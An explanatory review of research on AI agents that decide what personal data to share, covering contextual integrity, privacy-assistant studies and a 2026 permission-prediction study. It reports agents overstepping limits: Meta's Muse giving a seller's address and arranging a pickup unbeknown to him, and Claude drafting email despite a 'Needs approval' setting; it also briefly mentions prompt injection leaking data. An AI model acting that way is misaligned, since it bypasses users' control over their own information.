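# Letting AI systems learn and enforce personal privacy boundaries

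## What it means to let software decide what to share

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It sends messages, fills in forms and calls outside services, and much of that work involves sharing information about the person. Suppose a user tells an agent to book a table for four on Friday evening, and the restaurant's booking service asks for the user's phone number. The agent has the number in its memory and can send it, refuse, or stop and ask the user. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) opens with this seemingly harmless request.

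The developer can write one rule for all users about what an agent may share. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, call this a product-level policy and imagine one that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. Such a rule is too strict for a user who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants an agent to send a passport number. Alternatively, the agent can learn each user's limits, apply them, and go back to the user only when it cannot decide, a step usually called escalation.

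Agents already make such disclosures, sometimes badly. In September 2026, days after Meta launched its agent Muse, a man used it to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. According to screenshots he posted, Muse haggled with a buyer, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup without him realizing that anyone was coming. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) reported that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. For Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, the case raised the question of how much access agents should have. But access is only part of the problem, and disclosing the address cannot be all of it either, because a seller has to give one at some point to a buyer who is collecting an item.

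### Contextual integrity

The theory that researchers most often use to say where such trouble lies is contextual integrity, the work of the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Privacy in this sense is not secrecy, and more sharing does not automatically mean less of it. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or commerce. A full description of a flow has five parameters. For the restaurant they are:

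- data type: a phone number
- subject (the person the data is about): the user
- sender: the agent, acting for the user
- recipient: the restaurant
- condition of sharing, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle: the restaurant gets the number in order to hold the table

Changing any one of these can change the verdict. If the same person's number goes to an advertising company, sharing it is no longer an ordinary part of booking dinner. In the Muse case, the data type, subject and recipient were all normal for a secondhand sale, but the condition was not. Sellers usually give out an address after they have agreed to a visit, and this seller did not know about one.

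Nissenbaum argues that a description with a missing parameter is ambiguous because people fill the gap differently. A setting like "share my phone number: yes or no" has this problem because it doesn't specify who receives the number or under what condition.

The user's consent is only one possible condition for sharing information. Other conditions include the recipient keeping it in confidence, the law requiring its disclosure, or someone paying for it. Nissenbaum objects to treating the subject's control as the whole of privacy, which is somewhat at odds with an agent meant to learn what its user wants. Under contextual integrity, a disclosure can be wrong even if the user agreed to it, and it can be right even if the user objects, as when a doctor tells public health officials about a contagious patient.

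Purpose has no settled place in the scheme. A restaurant might use a customer's phone number to confirm a booking or to advertise special offers, and in both cases it has the same number from the same sender. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add a parameter for use, and that she was increasingly persuaded. Flemings and colleagues instead treat purpose as part of the transmission principle. Either way, an agent needs to account for purpose, because many people would accept the confirmation call but not the offers.

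A deeper dispute is whether norms exist at all for much of what agents do. Restaurants have taken phone numbers for decades, but there is no comparable history for what one person's agent may tell another company's agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work across many contexts at once and turn a single instruction into actions on several services. One position is that contextual integrity must be abandoned because agents do not yet operate in a space with well-defined norms. Nissenbaum's 2019 article offers a partial answer. For a practice without precedent, one can map the information flow by its five parameters, then weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. This works for a scholar or regulator with time to deliberate, but it is much less useful to an agent halfway through a booking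 form.

### Norms and personal boundaries

Even a clear norm describes what a community broadly accepts, not what a given person wants. Most people think it is fine to give a restaurant a phone number, but Flemings and colleagues point out that a user who has been restrictive about sharing in the past might still refuse. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "personal privacy boundary" for the point at which changes in a disclosure's content and context make it unacceptable to a particular person. People also disagree about what counts as a violation, so *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes that neither fixed filters nor a predefined list of sensitive details will be enough.

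A boundary can let an agent share some details and withhold others. Suppose one of the four guests has a severe allergy. The user might let the agent mention "an allergy at the table" but not the guest's name, or the name but not the story of the last hospital visit. Disclosures can vary separately in how much detail they give (granularity) and how easily someone can trace them to the person concerned (identifiability).

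The idea of a boundary comes from Communication Privacy Management theory, which the communication scholar Sandra Petronio set out in a 2002 book. The theory describes how people behave, and it starts from the premise that they believe they own their private information and have a right to control it, whatever the law says. Telling someone makes that person a co-owner. Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, describe three kinds of rule that an owner expects a co-owner to follow: who else may know (linkage rules), how much the co-owner may pass on (permeability rules), and how far the co-owner may use independent judgment (control rules). A rule can be strict ("Don't tell anybody, but") or loose ("Tell whoever you trust"). In these terms, a user who delegates a sharing decision to software gives it a fairly loose control rule.

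Co-owners have to negotiate because the sender, subject and recipient may each have a different idea of the rules. The guest who told the user about the allergy probably gave no thought to the user's agent. When co-owners fail to coordinate, the result is what the Center for Communication Privacy Management calls privacy turbulence, which can anger the people involved and damage trust.

Petronio and Child distinguish the stable influences on a person's privacy rules, such as culture, from what they call catalysts. These are events that can suddenly overturn a long-held rule, such as a spouse announcing a divorce. Software that learns from past decisions should do well to the extent that the stable influences dominate. After a catalyst, its record of the user is out of date, and nothing in the record shows this.

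### Eliciting, predicting and enforcing

Putting a privacy boundary into practice involves three separate tasks. Elicitation is finding out where the boundary lies, by asking the user, showing examples to accept or reject, or observing past decisions. Prediction is working out how the user would answer a new request. With a language model, developers often do this by in-context learning, which means putting the user's past decisions in the prompt for the model to imitate without retraining. Enforcement is making sure the data is then shared or withheld accordingly. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) divides the problem in much the same way and leaves enforcement to other work.

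Any of these jobs can fail while the others go well. A user may have clearly told the agent not to give restaurants their phone number, and the agent may have correctly predicted that this covers tonight's booking. The number can still leak if the booking page contains planted text that the language model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Wu and colleagues would therefore keep their permission software where the agent's language model can't directly access it. Michael and Roesner favor enforcement by ordinary program code, which is more predictable than a second language model acting as a guard. The two explanations of the Muse incident point to different failures. If Muse exceeded its permissions, enforcement failed. If it had authorization, enforcement worked, but the authorization didn't accurately reflect what the seller would accept.

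Elicitation has its own problem, because people may have no settled preference to find. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015), a review of behavioral research, describes people as uncertain about both the consequences of disclosure and what they want. The same person can be indifferent to privacy in one situation and acutely worried in another. Acquisti and colleagues also describe preferences as malleable, meaning that subtle factors can activate or suppress concern, and that companies with an interest in disclosure understand those factors better than their users do. Default settings are the standard example, since people keep them for convenience and often read them as advice. Offering people more control can have a similar effect by putting them at ease.

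An agent that learns from past decisions can mistake the effect of a form's design for the user's preference. If an old booking form had the box for sharing the phone number already ticked, the user's "yes" may reflect the form more than what the user wanted. How serious this problem is depends on how consistent people's choices are in practice, which a study can measure.

### How much the software takes over

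Software that helps with these decisions is called a privacy assistant, and assistants differ in how much of the work they do. One that only notifies tells the user that the restaurant wants a phone number, perhaps with a brief reason, and leaves the rest to the user. One that recommends also suggests an answer and waits for the user to confirm it. One that decides sends or withholds the number itself, and may or may not report this afterwards. It can still ask the user about unclear cases.

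I would be wary of calling recommendations a safe compromise if the point about defaults is right, since a user who confirms every suggestion without reading it has effectively let the software decide.

A standing permission, such as "always give restaurants my phone number", also saves the user from further questions, but the user makes the judgment once and the software only carries it out. Software that predicts the user's choices also decides on requests that the user never thought about.

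### Why ordinary permissions fit badly

Phones and computers already use two kinds of permission request. An install-time request appears once, before the program runs, and a runtime request appears when the program first tries to use a particular resource, such as the phone's location. Wu and colleagues argue that neither suits AI agents.

Asking for permission at installation assumes that someone knows in advance what the program will need. An agent finds this out as it works, partly from what other services send back. One restaurant asks for a phone number, another for a card to secure the booking, and a third for a date of birth. A user who has to decide about all of these at installation can refuse broadly, which leaves the agent of little use, or agree broadly, which gives it access to data that most tasks do not need. The latter is called over-permissioning. Wu and colleagues still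 see a place for install-time permission in simpler matters, such as connecting an agent to an existing account.

Asking for permission each time works on a phone because an app uses only a handful of resources. An agent may need several pieces of data for one errand, and a user who has to approve each one might as well fill in the form themselves. Current standards still rely on such approvals. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, bars those services from using its forms to ask for passwords or payment credentials. They may ask for contact details if the user can review the answer and decline, so a person is supposed to look at a restaurant's request for a phone number.

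Commercial agents have the same problem. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to prompt often or to let a language model approve actions with little user control. Claude, for instance, sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner could only observe these closed products from the outside, and the products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

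The worry about constant prompts is usually called privacy fatigue. *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior* (Choi, Park and Jung, 2018) defines it as weariness with having to think about online privacy, made up of emotional exhaustion and cynicism. The paper traces it to the difficulty of managing personal data and to repeated data breaches, so it is broader than annoyance at pop-ups. Most of the research reviewed in *Online Privacy Fatigue* (van der Schyff, Foster and colleagues, 2023) ties it to a loss of control. An assistant that answers silently removes the prompts, but a user who cannot see or correct its answers may feel even less in control.

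### The case for and against

The case for delegation is that people face too many decisions about what to share and make them poorly, and that AI agents will add more. Tired users agree to things they would refuse if they stopped to think, and even rested users often lack the facts. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) calls it a fundamental flaw of notice and consent that it assumes people can understand everything relevant at the moment of choice. She proposes better rules for each context, not a personal assistant. Zhang, Yi and Chen (2025) do favor an assistant. In *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, they argue that agents should learn users' preferences from feedback instead of waiting for users to control them. For this to work, the software has to predict a person's considered answer more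 reliably than that person gives it when tired, and detect the cases where it cannot.

One objection to delegation is the loss of control, which is among the reasons people give for refusing automatic decisions. If preferences form only in the situation and shift with the framing of the question, software may also be using old answers to predict a preference that does not exist yet. The assistant also needs data. Flemings and colleagues note that earlier privacy assistants required users to upload their preferences and past decisions to a central party, and a record of everything a person has refused to share is itself sensitive. Another question is whether an answer the user never saw counts as consent in law. The decision often concerns other people too. Even an agent that has learned its user's boundaries perfectly cannot infer from them whether the guest with the allergy wants the restaurant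 to hear of it.

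## Privacy assistants for phones and household devices

Before there were AI agents, researchers tried delegating a simpler task to software, choosing the permission settings for smartphone apps. According to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, a phone owner who wanted to choose every setting had to make well over a hundred decisions. A group at the university thought that most people's choices followed one of a few patterns. If so, software could ask a few questions, identify a person's pattern, and fill in the remaining settings.

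### An assistant for phone permissions

The group called these patterns privacy profiles, or sets of preferences that similar users share. *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones* (Liu, Lin and Sadeh, 2013) had already derived six profiles from the settings of 239,000 phone users. But those settings may not all reflect preferences, because many apps collect data in the background and some users may never have looked at the settings. Liu, Andersen and colleagues therefore started with people who had recently reviewed their settings when developing the assistant they presented in *Follow My Recommendations* (2016).

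Liu and colleagues described the method in an earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016). For two weeks, 84 Android users had a permission manager on their own phones that listed how often each app had requested their data and, where known, the likely purpose. In the second week, they also got a daily reminder, or "nudge", about what their apps were accessing. By the end, participants allowed 81% of the permissions the researchers analyzed. They denied 25% of those whose likely purposes included targeted advertising, compared with about 13% of those an app needed to function.

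Liu and colleagues then gave each participant a score for every combination of app category, permission and purpose, from −1 (always denied) to 1 (always allowed). They estimated the missing scores and grouped people whose scores were alike. This produced seven profiles of very unequal size. One permissive profile took in 67 of the 84 people, and another held two people who denied most requests. The other 15 people fell into five profiles, or about three people each. Even so, adding profiles to the prediction model raised its F1 score from 74% to 90%. (The F1 score combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the true positives it finds.)

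A new user answered at most five yes-or-no questions, which the assistant chose based on the phone's apps. For example, it asked about location and advertising only if an installed app used location for advertising. It then matched the user to a profile and recommended permissions to deny. The user could accept all the recommendations, change individual ones or reject them all.

In the final trial, 49 people used the assistant, while 23 others had only the permission manager and the nudges. The first group adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Nudges kept drawing their attention to their settings over the following days, but these users changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. Spice reports that they also ended up more comfortable with their settings than the group without the assistant.

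People tend to go along with suggested settings, so the acceptance rate of nearly four in five may overstate how often the assistant was right. The low rate of later changes is better evidence, because participants were willing to adjust permissions during that period but mostly kept the settings they had accepted. However, every recommendation was to deny a permission, and the nudges told people how much their apps were collecting, which gave them a reason to deny more rather than to restore access.

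In the trial covered by the draft, nine of 51 people rejected some or all of the assistant's recommendations. Seven of the nine said the advice would have restricted an app's features, and four said it didn't match their preferences. The assistant seems to have been better at learning what people would rather withhold than what they needed to share to get something done. An agent that books restaurants would have the same difficulty, since a user who dislikes giving out a phone number may still be willing to do so to get a table.

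The participants were also unusual. All had "rooted" phones, which give the owner full control of the operating system, and 78 of the 84 people behind the profiles were men. *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero, 2023) adds that the trial was too short to show whether the preferences were stable.

### Devices in other people's homes

The phone assistant only made recommendations, but Spice mentions that such an assistant might eventually prove trustworthy enough to make many of the decisions automatically. The next studies examined whether people would want that, and shifted from phones to the Internet of Things (connected devices such as cameras, speakers and presence sensors). A visitor usually can't change the settings of a camera in a friend's living room, and may not know it is there.

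Colnago, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Informing the Design of a Personalized Privacy Assistant*, interviewed 17 people about assistants that notify users, recommend choices or decide for them. The interviewees weighed wanting control against having too much to think about, and control generally mattered more. Some objected even to recommendations because they feared losing control over the decision. Colnago and colleagues left open how to handle automated consent and users who have resigned themselves to data collection.

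Seventeen interviews can bring out considerations like these, but they can't show how common each view is. The interviewers also didn't vary the situation systematically. Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024) did so in *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, a study of 1,126 people that used the same three kinds of assistant.

### Sorting people with nine questions

Marky and colleagues asked whether an assistant could base its behavior on a much broader kind of profile than Liu's assistant used. Liu's profiles recorded which permissions people had denied, while Marky's describe how much people know about protecting their privacy and how motivated they are to do it.

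Inverardi and colleagues trace this approach to Alan Westin, a law professor whose surveys divided the American public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. In 2016 Janna Dupree and colleagues replaced Westin's three groups with five, drawing mainly on 32 university-educated people aged 22 to 35. Marky and colleagues started with these five groups and asked 67 people to rate their own knowledge and motivation as low, medium or high. The ratings of 27 people matched none of the five groups, so the researchers added four more to cover all nine combinations.

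To assign people to profiles, they wrote a questionnaire of nine statements, such as "I know how to protect my information privacy" and "I make quick decisions". They had given 150 people a much longer set of questions, and two researchers inspected plots of the answers to pick out items that seemed to separate the profiles. The method treats a person's nine answers as a point *x* and looks for the profile whose average answers *μ* are nearest. In the main study the measure of nearness was the Mahalanobis distance:

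*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *S* is the profile's covariance matrix, which describes how its members' answers vary together. Two of the nine statements are about putting off important decisions, so someone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other. Ordinary distance would count that trait twice, and the Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. But estimating *S* requires enough people in each profile. Only four people were "concerned laymen" (low knowledge, medium motivation), so Marky and colleagues had to drop that profile.

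They tested the questionnaire on 200 people before the main study. Each participant read a description of the assigned profile, without its title, and rated the fit from one to five. The average rating was 3.83, but 60 people gave a three or lower. These people then read all nine descriptions and chose the one that fit them best, which raised the average to 4.19.

This support is weaker than it looks. All four new descriptions include a statement that privacy is important to the person, which most people would accept about themselves. The 200 participants also rated assignments made using ordinary distance, and nobody in the main study saw their profile, so no one checked the revised method in the same way. Most importantly, people who agree with a description of their attitudes may still disagree with the decisions software would base on it. Later research on individual messages found that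 broad traits predict personal boundaries poorly.

### Reasons for and against automatic decisions

Marky and colleagues recruited the 1,126 participants through the online survey platform Prolific. Before mentioning any particular situation, they explained the three assistants with screenshots and asked participants to rank them. The recommending assistant was the first choice of 465 people, the notifying assistant of 399, and the deciding assistant of the remaining 262. Most participants (57.5%) ranked the deciding assistant last.

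Participants also explained their rankings in their own words. People who liked the deciding assistant mostly mentioned convenience: 45 said that it decides automatically, 36 that they would have to decide only once, 31 that it saves time, and 23 that they would not have to do anything. The objections were more numerous and more varied:

- 211 people wanted to make conscious decisions themselves
- 58 wanted to know what devices were present, what they collected and what the assistant decided
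- 51 did not trust AI
- 43 wanted to keep control
- 34 did not want the assistant itself to collect or process data about them

Twenty people also disliked the idea of the recommending assistant storing their preferences, and 14 worried that its advice might be biased. But 258 people valued it for leaving them in full control. The notifying assistant needs no data about its user, which appealed to participants who knew a lot about privacy, though 75 people complained about annoying notifications or having to make decisions.

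These counts include only the reasons people chose to write down, so they understate how many would have agreed with each reason if asked. They still show that most of the resistance was not about mistakes. Better predictions might win over some of the 51 people who distrusted AI, but would do little to persuade the 211 who wanted to make the decision themselves.

### Results by number of requests, place and data

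Each participant then ranked the assistants again in 18 imagined scenarios. The scenarios combined two places (the participant's home or another household), three types of data (video, audio and biometric data; consumer behavior, such as whether someone has used up a product; and presence in a room) and three frequencies (5, 25 or 100 requests a day). Participants also said whether they would allow the data collection.

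The number of requests had the largest effect on which assistant people wanted. At five requests a day, people ranked each of the three assistants first about equally often, but the deciding assistant had the worst average rank because so many other people ranked it low. At 25 a day, or one to two an hour, 49.4% ranked the deciding assistant first, and at 100 a day, 61.4% did.

Marky and colleagues write in their abstract that participants "exclusively preferred" full automation above one request an hour, but their detailed results are less uniform. At 25 requests a day, the deciding and recommending assistants had practically the same average rank, and even at 100 a day, nearly four in ten people ranked something other than full automation first. The claim is more accurate for profiles than for individuals, since the deciding assistant was the leading choice in nearly every profile once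 requests reached 25 a day. One exception was the "motivated laymen", who still wanted notifications or recommendations at that frequency in other people's homes, but there were only 15 of them.

The profiles differed mainly when there were few requests. The names below are Dupree's and Marky's, though Marky and colleagues came to think some of the names were too judgmental and proposed replacements.

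| Profile | Knowledge | Motivation | Usual preference at five requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | high | high | notifying |
| Expert | high | medium | notifying |
| Lazy expert | high | low | deciding, but mostly recommending in other households |
| Technician | medium | high | notifying in most cases |
| Struggling amateur | medium | medium | recommending, leaning to deciding at home |
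| Lazy amateur | medium | low | recommending, leaning to deciding at home |
| Motivated layman | low | high | notifying or recommending |
| Marginally concerned | low | low | deciding, with exceptions in other households |

Motivation seems to affect people's willingness to let software decide more than knowledge does. Lazy experts know as much as fundamentalists but were much more willing to delegate. An assistant that gave its most knowledgeable users the most control would therefore give lazy experts more than they want.

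Location had a smaller effect. People ranked the recommending assistant above the deciding one in other households, but ranked the two about equally at home. They also allowed 46.5% of data collection at home and 36.1% elsewhere. Marky and colleagues nonetheless advise giving users the most control at home, arguing that people consider it more private. Technicians' wish for notifications about presence sensors at home supports this advice, but the sample as a whole wanted more control in other households. One plausible reason is that people had chosen the devices in their own homes and knew what the devices did.

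The type of data had little effect on which assistant people wanted but a large effect on whether they would share it. Participants allowed only 24.8% of the requests for video, audio and biometric data, and a majority in every profile refused them in all six scenarios. They allowed 45.3% of the requests for consumer behavior data. Marky and colleagues give 45.7% for presence data, which is probably a mistake. Everyone answered the same number of scenarios for each data type, so the three rates should average 41.3%, the overall rate. If the other two rates are correct, the rate for presence data should be about 54%.

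People in the highly motivated profiles refused nearly everything except some presence sensing, whereas the marginally concerned allowed nearly everything except biometric data. The profiles therefore give some information about what people will share. For biometric data, however, asking nine questions first would have added nothing, because a single rule of refusal would have matched the majority in every profile.

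### Trust or exhaustion

Within one survey, the deciding assistant went from most people's last choice to their first. The other assistants became less attractive at 100 requests a day only because of the work of answering. Greater trust in the deciding assistant is an unlikely explanation, because participants learned nothing about its accuracy during the survey and its description stayed the same. Marky and colleagues also interpret the shift as trading control for convenience.

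Nobody in the study actually received 100 requests a day, so participants were predicting that they would get tired of answering, not reporting exhaustion. That can be a sensible judgment, since a person may prefer to decide everything personally and still conclude that the hundredth question about a presence sensor is not worth the interruption.

Some of the shift may come from people who would be happy to answer once and have the software repeat their answer, rather than from people who want to hand over judgment. The ranking didn't include that option, so they could express this preference only by choosing the assistant that decides. The 36 people who liked having to decide only once may have wanted something similar. Marky and colleagues recommend a "remember me" function, but they did not test one against the three assistants.

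As requests rose from 5 to 100 a day, the share that people allowed fell from 45.7% to 36.6%. Some of those who chose automation at the highest frequency may have wanted software that would refuse requests for them. One participant wrote that the notifying assistant might have been more desirable if it automatically denied requests the user ignored. Choosing automation should therefore not be taken as willingness to let an assistant share data at its own discretion.

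An experiment could separate some of these explanations by adding the missing options and telling participants how often the assistant that makes the decisions gets them wrong. If people facing 100 requests a day ranked an unreliable assistant as highly as a reliable one, trust would be very unlikely to explain their ranking.

Developers partly control how many requests people see. If frequent requests are enough to make people delegate their decisions, a company that wants more automatic sharing can get it by asking more often, and can then say that its users chose this. Marky and colleagues advise keeping the number of decisions low so that users can stay in control.

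### How far the results carry

The participants were 27 years old on average, 61% were men, and 37% were students. Marky and colleagues argue that the sample probably did not distort the spread of profiles, because the spread resembled that in their earlier studies. But people in those studies were also young and mostly had degrees, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Age may well matter for delegation. *Investigating How Users Imagine Their Personal Privacy Assistant* (2023) identified two groups of users who differed in age and privacy concern, as well as in how involved they wanted to be in decisions and who they wanted to supply the assistant. The percentages from Marky's survey are therefore a poor guide to what a 60-year-old would want, though the effect of request frequency was so large that it would probably appear in an older sample too.

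The scenarios also left out much of what contextual integrity treats as essential. They named the data and the place, but not who would receive the data or how the recipient would use it. About 65% of participants said they had enough information to decide. Another 6.5% asked for details such as the purpose, who could see the data and how long it would be stored. Participants who felt they knew enough may have filled the gaps with different assumptions, which is the ambiguity Nissenbaum warns about.

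Finally, 58% of participants had not heard of the Internet of Things before the survey. They learned about it, and about three assistants they had never used, in a session that took 18 minutes on average, so their answers show only which assistant sounded best in a short description. People might become more willing to use an assistant that makes decisions for them as they see it get things right, or much less willing after it lets a friend's camera record them. Liu's trial put an assistant on people's own phones, but only for days, and the user always made the final decision.

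## Data permissions for an AI agent: a study of 205 people and a model that predicts them

In a study presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu and colleagues asked people what data an AI agent could share during everyday tasks, then built a model to predict each person's answers. Unlike Marky's survey, the researchers told participants who wanted the data and for what task. Five other systems among the 21 that Michael and Roesner surveyed also predict what a user would permit, but from context, such as the user's request. Wu and colleagues' model learns from permissions the user has already granted or refused.

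### Training an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants imagined living in 2049 and training a personal assistant named Mira. The researchers promised them that Mira would manage permissions "so you never have to decide each one individually!" (instructions reproduced in *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram, 2026).

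Each participant answered 20 permission questions. A question began with a request to Mira, such as planning a weekend in San Francisco with some surfing. It then listed the requested data and the app that would receive each item. For example, a weather app would receive the trip's dates and location, and a local search app would receive these and the planned activities. One question therefore called for several decisions. For each decision, participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or answer yes or no and add "ask me next time".

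"Always" and "never" are standing instructions, which the assistant can apply from then on. The other two answers settle only the current request.

In five of the 20 questions, the list also included data that the task did not need. In the San Francisco example, the unnecessary data seems to have been the content of the user's email, which the local search app requested. Every question came with a warning that Mira or the apps might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. In five separate questions, participants picked the tools and data they thought a task required, so the researchers could compare their choices with what the task actually needed.

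Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy. Earlier research had found that such questions make people more cautious, and Wu and colleagues wanted participants to be as careful as they would be when training a real assistant. But the survey carried no real risk, since letting Mira share a bank password did not reveal a participant's actual password.

### Standing permission by domain, tool and data type

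Wu and colleagues give two figures for how many participants chose "always share" at least once, 95.1% and 82.8%. The lower figure is correct, because their graph shows that 17.2% of participants never chose "always". The graph also shows that 68% chose "never" at least once. The 95.1% figure only makes sense as the share of participants who gave a standing instruction of either kind, "always" or "never". Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* repeated the mistake, reporting that about 95% had granted automatic sharing.

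How often people gave standing instructions varied by domain, or area of life. The figures below are shares of decisions, not of people, and cover only data that the task needed. The last column combines the two "ask me next time" answers.

| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
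| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

Even in finance, people seldom refused permanently and mostly wanted Mira to ask again. People who worried about a particular domain responded similarly. Participants who named travel as one of their main privacy concerns chose "always" for only 20.3% of travel decisions, but they also chose "never" less often than others did (3.8%). About three-quarters of their answers were "ask me next time". They seem to have wanted a say each time, rather than to share less. The pattern did not hold for entertainment, where people who named it as a concern gave slightly more standing permission than the average participant.

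Permissions could differ as much within a domain as between domains. In travel, participants chose "always" for 50.8% of the weather app's requests but only 17.8% of the cloud drive's. They answered "yes, but ask me next time" to 56.3% of the cloud drive's requests. They were willing to share its documents, such as passport scans and visa records, when a trip required it, but did not want Mira to fetch them on its own. Permissions for the same tool also varied by domain, with participants choosing "always" for the calendar in 54.8% of health decisions and 43.8% of work decisions.

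A blanket permission for "travel" or "the calendar" would therefore be too broad, as contextual integrity would predict. But the survey can't show how much of the gap between the weather app and the cloud drive is due to the recipient, because the two tools requested different data. People might have been just as reluctant to share their passports with the weather app.

Wu and colleagues measured disagreement about each data type by the standard deviation of people's answers. With a yes coded as 1 and a no as 0, this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion who said yes. Its maximum is 0.5, when people split evenly. Account credentials scored 0.498, a split of roughly 54 to 46. Driver's license numbers, passport documents and bank details were also among the most divisive. Music listening history scored 0.125, which means about 98% gave the same answer.

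Wu's explanation that people disagree about sensitive data can't be complete, because medical test results were among the ten data types people agreed on most. Perhaps people found it obvious that a hospital booking service should see test results, but less obvious who should see a driver's license.

Older participants were more reserved. Those over 55 chose "always" for 25.5% of decisions, compared with 35.0% for those under 25.

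### Sharing data that the task did not need

Almost all participants (97.0%) shared at least one piece of data the task did not need, and 91.1% withheld at least one piece it required. People were more careful with data they recognized as sensitive. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases and a child's name in 65.1%. But they shared the name of a Slack workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the task did not need it, possibly because they were unsure what it was for.

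It is harder to say how much each person overshared. Wu and colleagues write that 90% of participants overshared on at least 15.4% of the requests they encountered, and that 18.7% of participants gave appropriate answers for at least 90% of data types. These percentages cannot have the same denominator, because if 90% of people were wrong at least 15.4% of the time, no more than 10% could have been right at least 90% of the time. The 15.4% may be a share of unneeded items only.

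People were much more likely to share an item if they thought the task needed it. This table compares their view of what was necessary with the researchers' view. "Shared" includes both "always" and "yes, but ask me next time".

| Actually needed | Participant thought it needed | Shared | "Always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 41.8% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| No | Yes | 78% | 30.2% |
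| No | No | 37.6% | 16.6% |

When participants mistakenly thought a piece of data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time, roughly twice as often as when they recognized that it was not needed. Wu and colleagues conclude that many users tend to believe an agent even when it is wrong. But participants picked out the necessary data themselves, so some may have been relying on their own guess about how the app worked rather than on the agent.

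Asking the user again would not help much in either case. Nearly half of the answers in this group were "yes, but ask me next time", and a person who still thinks the app needs the data will presumably say yes again. Telling users whether the task can go ahead without the data would be more useful. A model that learns from these answers will also learn to repeat them, and it will look accurate because its predictions match what users said.

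The researchers' standard for what data each tool needed is also questionable. They listed each tool's functions and the data these required, then treated that list as correct. They therefore seem to count refusing to share an account password as under-permissioning, even though the Model Context Protocol bars services from requesting passwords through its forms. A participant who refused may have been following safer practices than those built into the imaginary banking app.

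Wu and colleagues regard many of these refusals as deliberate, partly because 36.8% of those who withheld a Social Security number had listed finance among their main privacy concerns. But participants had to choose three domains out of eight, according to the instructions that Flemings and Annavaram reproduce. Someone choosing at random would include finance 37.5% of the time, so the 36.8% figure is not evidence that the refusals were deliberate. The equivalent figure for account passwords was 50%, but that was only 15 people.

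### When the agent requests too much

The five questions with unneeded data also tested how people react to an agent's mistakes. The share of participants who chose "always" at least once fell from 82.8% in the ordinary questions to 74.4% in those with unneeded data, and the share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that people keep reassessing their trust in an agent as they grant permissions, and allow it less freedom when it makes mistakes.

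The fall in "always" is weak evidence for this. Participants answered 15 ordinary questions but only five with unneeded data, so they had fewer chances to choose "always" at least once among those five. Some of the fall would probably have occurred even if the mistakes had made no difference. Among people who gave standing instructions, the rate of "always" hardly changed.

The rise in "never" is more convincing because it happened even though there were fewer questions. Still, it may only mean that people refused the data that did not belong. To show a loss of trust, a study would have to find that people became stricter about *necessary* data after catching a mistake, and this comparison does not separate necessary data from data that did not belong.

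### How the model predicts an answer

Predicting someone's answers from earlier ones only works if the person is fairly consistent, and many participants were. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart home tasks, compared with between 32% and 44% in shopping, finance and travel.

Of the pairs of participants who saw the same requests, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because most people approved most requests. Two people who each approved 69.3% of requests at random (the approval rate in the model's test data) would agree on 57% of them. Research on individual messages has found much lower agreement, both between people and within the same person's answers. The survey took only about 18 minutes, so it can't show whether people would have answered the same way a month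 later.

The model combines two methods. Suppose a user has allowed a calendar app to access her travel dates but has refused to give a tax app her Social Security number. A booking app now requests her passport number.

The first method is in-context learning. A prompt gives a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) the role of a permission assistant and describes the user's age range, gender, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The prompt also lists her past decisions, each with the original request, the tool and the data type. The language model returns "allow" or "deny" for the passport number, with a confidence score. Because it works from text, it can make a prediction even for a data type that no user has made a decision about.

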